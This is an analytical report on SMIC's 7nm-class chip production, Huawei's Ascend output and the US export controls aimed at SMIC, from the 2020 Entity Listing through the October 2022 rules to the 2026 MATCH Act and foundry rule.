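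A yield figure also means little without the size of the die. If defects fall at random across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as the die gets larger. On that simple model, a process that yields 20% on the 910B's 665mm² die would yield about 77% on the 107mm² Kirin 9000S. SMIC could therefore have a workable phone chip business and a poor AI chip business on the same line. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400mm² where the 910C used two of about 665mm², and yield is the likely reason. At the same defect rate, the smaller die would yield about 38%.

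TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for large AI chips. Epoch AI believes SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's 950 on N+3, and that one version of the chip was in mass production early in the year. Both could be right if Huawei or the Chinese state is willing to pay for the wasted silicon.

### Huawei, the queue and the third quarter

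Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 processors will together have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. SMIC did not make all the dies in Huawei's Ascend processors. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls, and say Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025. MERICS, a German research institute on China, saw Huawei's use of TSMC as a sign of continuing trouble making advanced chips in China.

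Analysts disagree on whether SMIC is still the bottleneck. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues point instead to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed an AI processor, which China has barely begun to produce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's lines as a more pressing constraint than chip design. The answer depends heavily on the capacity estimate. At 16 good dies per wafer and two dies per processor, 50,000 wafers a month would yield 4.8 million 910Cs a year, far more than Huawei can find memory for. At 20,000 wafers the figure is 1.9 million, and phone chips and fourteen other designers would have to share the same lines, so SMIC would still be holding Huawei back.

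Some relief may come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

SMIC's finances look healthy. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times. Revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier, the gross margin was 29.9% and the fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). But these results mostly reflect older technology. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed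 the better-than-expected sales to AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which foundries generally make at mature nodes.

### Did the restrictions slow SMIC?

The case that the listing failed is that BIS set the threshold at 10nm, and nineteen months later TechInsights found a 7nm SMIC chip. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), published after the Mate 60 Pro came out, called it "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing", although it was about the October 2022 rules.

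The best defence of the restrictions is that SMIC had a head start. Abt noted that it had worked on 7nm for many years, so the arrival of a chip already in development in 2020 does not show what SMIC could have done without restrictions. This is a good argument for restrictions in general, but it only weakly supports this rule. If SMIC had already taped out a chip below the rule's threshold, officials should have expected that it could still make 7nm chips under a control that let it keep its existing machines.

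Others hold that the restrictions achieved their aim of slowing SMIC. Thea Kendler, then a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the Kirin 9000S might not match the market in performance or yield, and that controls were "meaningful in slowing China's advanced technology acquisition" (Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*). Stronger evidence has emerged since. SMIC's best process has half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, and Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can get beyond a 5nm equivalent before the end of the decade. Huawei's purchases from TSMC are perhaps the strongest evidence, since a company with enough good dies at home would hardly take that risk.

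SMIC was already behind TSMC before the restrictions. It began 14nm production about five years after TSMC's comparable process, and its 7nm phone chip came five years after TSMC introduced 7nm in 2018. SMIC's N+3 process reached customers about five years after TSMC's N6, so by transistor density alone, the gap has stayed roughly constant. The restrictions have instead reduced SMIC's volume and yield and raised its costs, and these effects should grow as more layers need quadruple patterning.

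A third view is that Washington gave SMIC a protected market. Chinese companies supplied nearly 60% of its revenue in 2019 and now supply 90.8%. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that sanctions gave the company captive AI customers, and it has been able to raise prices. Chinese toolmakers have gained as well. Ma cites a statement by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that its lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines.

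Those machines are dry, however. Without the film of water, their numerical aperture stays below 1, so they cannot replace immersion machines for a 7nm chip's finest layers. The worldwide AI boom would also have filled SMIC's older production lines even without sanctions, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2020. The captive market for AI chips comes more from the limits on Nvidia's sales and on Huawei's access to TSMC than from SMIC's place on the Entity List.

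The listing's effect is hard to separate from that of other restrictions and market conditions. The Dutch had withheld EUV machines since 2019, which accounts for most of the extra patterning. From October 2022, broader American rules covered many of the tools SMIC needed to expand. The listing was therefore the main new restriction on SMIC's equipment for only about 22 months. In that time SMIC shipped its first 7nm-class chips, and suppliers got nearly all the licences they applied for. SMIC put most of its 2021 budget into older processes. The listing may have contributed to that choice by making advanced capacity harder to build, but a global shortage of older chips that year gave SMIC good reason to make it anyway.

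## How did the listing lead to the October 2022 controls, and what has followed?

By December 2021, a year after the listing, the Defense Department had proposed closing the loopholes through which SMIC still bought critical American technology, and some Commerce officials were trying to block the idea, according to The Hindu, relaying The Wall Street Journal. *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* (Leonard and King, 2021) reported that one draft replaced "uniquely required" with "capable for use", so a machine that could make advanced chips would face the strict policy even if it could also make simple ones. McCaul and Rubio had asked for nearly the same change three days after the listing.

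On 16 December, the National Security Council called in deputies from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy to discuss it. Much of the disagreement was about whether to act alone, which the Defense Department and the council were willing to do. Commerce wanted other toolmaking countries to agree first, because Tokyo Electron of Japan and rivals in South Korea and Taiwan could otherwise take over the sales that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research lost. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that a control that allies did not match was "not effective".

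The world was also short of chips, and carmakers alone expected to lose more than $200 billion in sales. A "capable for use" test would have covered many machines bound for SMIC's older lines, which made the kinds of chips that were scarce. McCaul was therefore too quick to say that SMIC's licensing policy had "nothing to do" with the shortage.

The proposal did not change SMIC's entry, and the unanimity rule for such changes favoured anyone who wanted to keep the old wording.

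### The rule of 7 October 2022

In October 2022, BIS wrote rules for the whole of China and left SMIC's entry unchanged. The computing part of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for powerful AI chips and computers that contain them. It also restricted items for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet. New foreign direct product rules extended these controls to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS applied another such rule to 28 Chinese companies and institutes already on the Entity List, but not to SMIC.

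The rest of the rule deals with chipmaking. Suppliers now needed a licence to send certain advanced tools anywhere in China. BIS also introduced an end-use control, which depends on how an item will be used, not who buys it. It covers any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary spare part, if the supplier knows the item will help develop or make chips at a Chinese fab that produces advanced ones. Logic chips, which do the computing in phones and AI processors, count as advanced at 16/14nm or below. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* also lists memory thresholds of 18nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND.

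BIS allowed no licence exceptions to the end-use control and set a presumption of denial for licence applications. It instead reviewed applications case by case for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries.

BIS also began requiring "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence to ship or service goods not subject to the EAR, or to help others do so, if this would support advanced chip production in China. The listing had no such rule because it applied only to items subject to the EAR. An American engineer could have maintained a Dutch lithography machine at SMIC in 2021, provided no controlled parts or technology were involved, but would have needed a licence to do so on an advanced production line after 12 October 2022.

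Consider an American etching machine that works at both 28nm and 7nm and is not among the tools that BIS controls by type.

| Destination | December 2020 listing | With the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC fab making 14nm or 7nm chips | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
| SMIC fab making only 28nm chips | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Unlisted Chinese fab making 7nm chips | Listing does not apply | Presumption of denial |
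| Unlisted Chinese fab making only 28nm chips | Listing does not apply | Usually no licence needed |

After October 2022, suppliers no longer benefited if a machine also worked at older nodes, because the licensing decision now depended on which chips the fab made. The rule also covered SMIC's 14nm line, which had fallen under the listing's milder policy because of the 10nm threshold. SMIC fabs making only older chips were no worse off than before.

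BIS expected its end-use controls on chipmaking to bring in only 25 more licence applications a year. By comparison, suppliers had filed 206 involving SMIC in little more than five months after November 2020. The estimate was probably so small because SMIC's suppliers already had to apply, and few others would apply when BIS had said it would presume denial.

According to BIS, the restrictions on chipmaking items took effect the day it released them, which left little chance to stockpile American tools. The controls on AI chips took effect two weeks later.

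### Did the listing lead to the rule?

BIS did not say that the SMIC listing led to the October 2022 controls, and it never mentioned SMIC in the rule's preamble, which runs to about ten pages of the Federal Register. The computing controls clearly have other origins. BIS justified them by China's use of AI and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens, and it noted China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The earlier listings it cited, going back to 2015, were mostly of supercomputing centres and the companies around them. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) links the October controls to a new approach that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, set out in a speech on 16 September.

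The listing's connection with the chipmaking controls is stronger, though circumstantial. Some of the same departments had argued over SMIC's access to tools ten months earlier. The new threshold was close to the 16nm that McCaul and Rubio had requested in 2020. BIS again cited military-civil fusion, and it wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests, much as Ross had argued when he announced the listing. BIS also acted alone, as the Defense Department had wanted, and promised to replace its equipment controls if an international export-control regime adopted its own.

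CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes the listing and the October policy as sharing the aim of keeping China from making more advanced chips, but it does not say that one caused the other. SMIC was by far the most important Chinese foundry making logic chips at 14nm or below in 2022, so a control on such fabs largely applied to SMIC, whether or not BIS named it. The listing's weaknesses probably helped shape the fab control, but they explain little about the limits on AI chips, which BIS could have imposed even if it had never listed SMIC.

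### Older fabs and the wafer bridge

A control based on a fab's products works only if tools stay in the fab they were bought for. SMIC owned both older and advanced fabs, and it could still buy tools for the older ones. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes Chinese chipmakers placing a nominally older fab beside an advanced one and connecting them with a "wafer bridge" that let wafers pass between them. A machine bought for the older fab could then process advanced chips without being moved.

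Chinese customs data suggest that fabs were buying better tools. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average for ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20%. The difference mostly reflects a shift towards more advanced machines. The trend was especially strong in Shanghai, where SMIC has its 7nm lines, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei was building a network of fabs. However, 28nm and memory lines also use immersion machines, and customs records do not show which line a machine went to.

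BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. According to Rhodium Group, BIS cut the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for advanced lithography equipment to push the Netherlands to adopt stricter controls on DUV machines.

Some in Congress already wanted more than export controls. That month McCaul and Gallagher (2023) asked Sullivan for "full blocking sanctions" on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut both companies off from the American financial system as well as American technology. BIS preferred to wait. At a hearing in March 2024, Alan Estevez pointed out that SMIC had acquired tools before the October 2023 update. "Those tools will ossify over time," he said, "and that process will be degraded" (Export Compliance Daily, *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*, 2024). His forecast depended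 on nobody maintaining the tools. The rules barred American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies could continue to do so.

The next set of rules, on 2 December 2024, targeted SMIC more directly. BIS put sixteen organisations, including several SMIC subsidiaries, under a new foreign direct product rule and set a presumption of denial for multiple SMIC entities. Rhodium read the product rule as so broad that a single American chip in a foreign tool could make the tool subject to it. BIS also created a control category for tools that work at both old and new nodes, including some that help with DUV multiple patterning. The listing's "uniquely required" wording had left these tools under case-by-case review.

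The new rules had large exemptions. Suppliers in Japan and the Netherlands were exempt on the understanding that their governments would impose equivalent rules, so the US rules affected companies in South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan more than they affected ASML. A new licence exception also let suppliers sell certain restricted fabs equipment for making older chips.

Days later John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained to Raimondo that BIS had applied different restrictions to different parts of SMIC, according to BNN Bloomberg's *GOP China Panel Chair Slams US Chip Curbs for Huawei Loopholes* (2024). BIS had told suppliers to treat a physical link to an advanced fab as a red flag to resolve before shipping. Moolenaar's letter, published by the China Select Committee, mentioned a wafer bridge between two SMIC fabs and accused BIS of creating a "new loophole"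 for connected sites, while Rhodium saw the same provision as an attempt to close one. The provision is weaker than a ban, and its value depends on whether suppliers can find out what happens inside a Chinese fab. Rhodium doubted that many could, but thought the uncertainty might deter some from selling.

### The MATCH Act

BIS made no substantial change to its equipment controls in 2025. The pressure for tighter controls came from Congress and former officials such as Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire (2025) told a House hearing in November that equipment controls were the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States had in its technology competition with China.

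On 2 April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its opening findings name SMIC among companies that "warrant comprehensive export controls". Its operative part refers to SMIC through a 2022 defence law and treats any site that SMIC owns, controls or has ever owned as a "covered facility". In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Baumgartner's office lists every SMIC fab, subsidiary and affiliate as covered.

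BIS would have to apply a policy of denial to the etching machine bound for a SMIC fab that makes only 28nm chips, because SMIC owns the fab. The tool's other uses and the fab's output would not matter. The wafer bridge would also stop mattering, since the fabs at both ends would be off limits. However, suppliers would lose their sales to SMIC's older lines.

The bill would also ban sales of "chokepoint" equipment to almost any fab in China. Officials would classify equipment by whether China or another country of concern already makes a comparable tool in high volume. This seems a better test than "uniquely required", because a tool's node is a poor guide to how easily a buyer can replace it. All DUV immersion machines would count as chokepoint equipment. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) notes that ASML currently needs a licence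 only for its more advanced models.

Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) describes a bill whose central aim is to hold American and allied toolmakers to the same limits. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If they missed the deadline, Washington would have to claim jurisdiction over the foreign tools itself.

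ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* regards the limits on servicing as the most important part of the act. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines could stop working within a year without them. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because many of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and could keep doing the same work for someone else. Parts would be harder to find. An immersion machine regularly needs its laser light source replaced, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might offer a substitute. Losing servicing could hurt SMIC more than most Chinese chipmakers, because its multiple patterning relies heavily on immersion machines.

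The bill as introduced would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk also overstates when it describes the controls as almost immutable once Congress has passed them. Until then, though, no president could trade them away in talks with Beijing, as a president can with controls that exist only in BIS rules.

#### Objections and amendments

The Dutch government opposes the bill because it thinks each country should decide its own export controls. In November 2026, members of the Dutch parliament backed the government, and some called for European measures to protect ASML, according to a Digitimes report relayed by 凤凰网 in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML argues that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese tools. In July, China's government called the bill and two related measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply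 chains*).

ASML has a lot to lose, since China will supply about a fifth of its revenue this year and up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its argument still has some support. Rhodium reports that sales at China's five largest listed makers of front-end chip tools grew at an annual rate of 30% or more for nine straight quarters up to late 2024. But foreign tools were still arriving during that period, so Chinese fabs evidently had reasons to buy local tools without a full ban. The argument is also much stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are close to good enough, than for immersion lithography, where China has no proven replacement.

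The sponsors softened the bill within weeks. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 17 April that the revised text was more targeted but kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines. One provision removed was a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in very cold silicon. Tom's Hardware considered this a small concession, since BIS already restricted those tools for advanced fabs. The bill still named five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC.

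*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and they expected to release the combined text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Both chambers still have to vote on it.

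Negotiators have also changed the terms on servicing. The original bill imposed a policy of denial for covered fabs, but Faisal reports that ASML would now need American permission to service restricted tools in China. How much this weakens the bill depends on how BIS would judge the applications. SMIC's suppliers also needed permission under the 2020 listing, and BIS granted it more than 90% of the time.

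### The November 2026 foundry rule

While Congress worked on SMIC's supply of machines, BIS changed a rule that could affect demand for SMIC's chips. A foreign foundry that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence, unless the customer or the company that packages the chip meets certain conditions. The presumption is meant to stop Chinese designers from getting AI chips from TSMC by falsely describing them or using a front company. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had asked for tougher rules on foundries for that reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026).

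BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, gave designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Those places include China and now Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A Chinese designer that can no longer satisfy TSMC's checks may have to turn to a Chinese foundry, and SMIC is the only one with an established 7nm-class business.

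The same rule could bring SMIC work in another way. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies will need a licence for their advanced AI chips. Chinese AI developers that lose access to those data centres will have more reason to buy Huawei processors, the newest of which SMIC makes. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills accompanying the MATCH Act, would add to that incentive by barring Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

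SMIC may not be able to take many of these orders. Chip designers are already waiting for capacity on its advanced lines, so new demand would probably raise its prices before its output. A designer leaving TSMC's 5nm or 3nm process would also have to rework its chip for N+3, which is less dense, and accept a slower or more power-hungry product. The MATCH Act would make it harder for SMIC to add the machines it needs to fill these orders.
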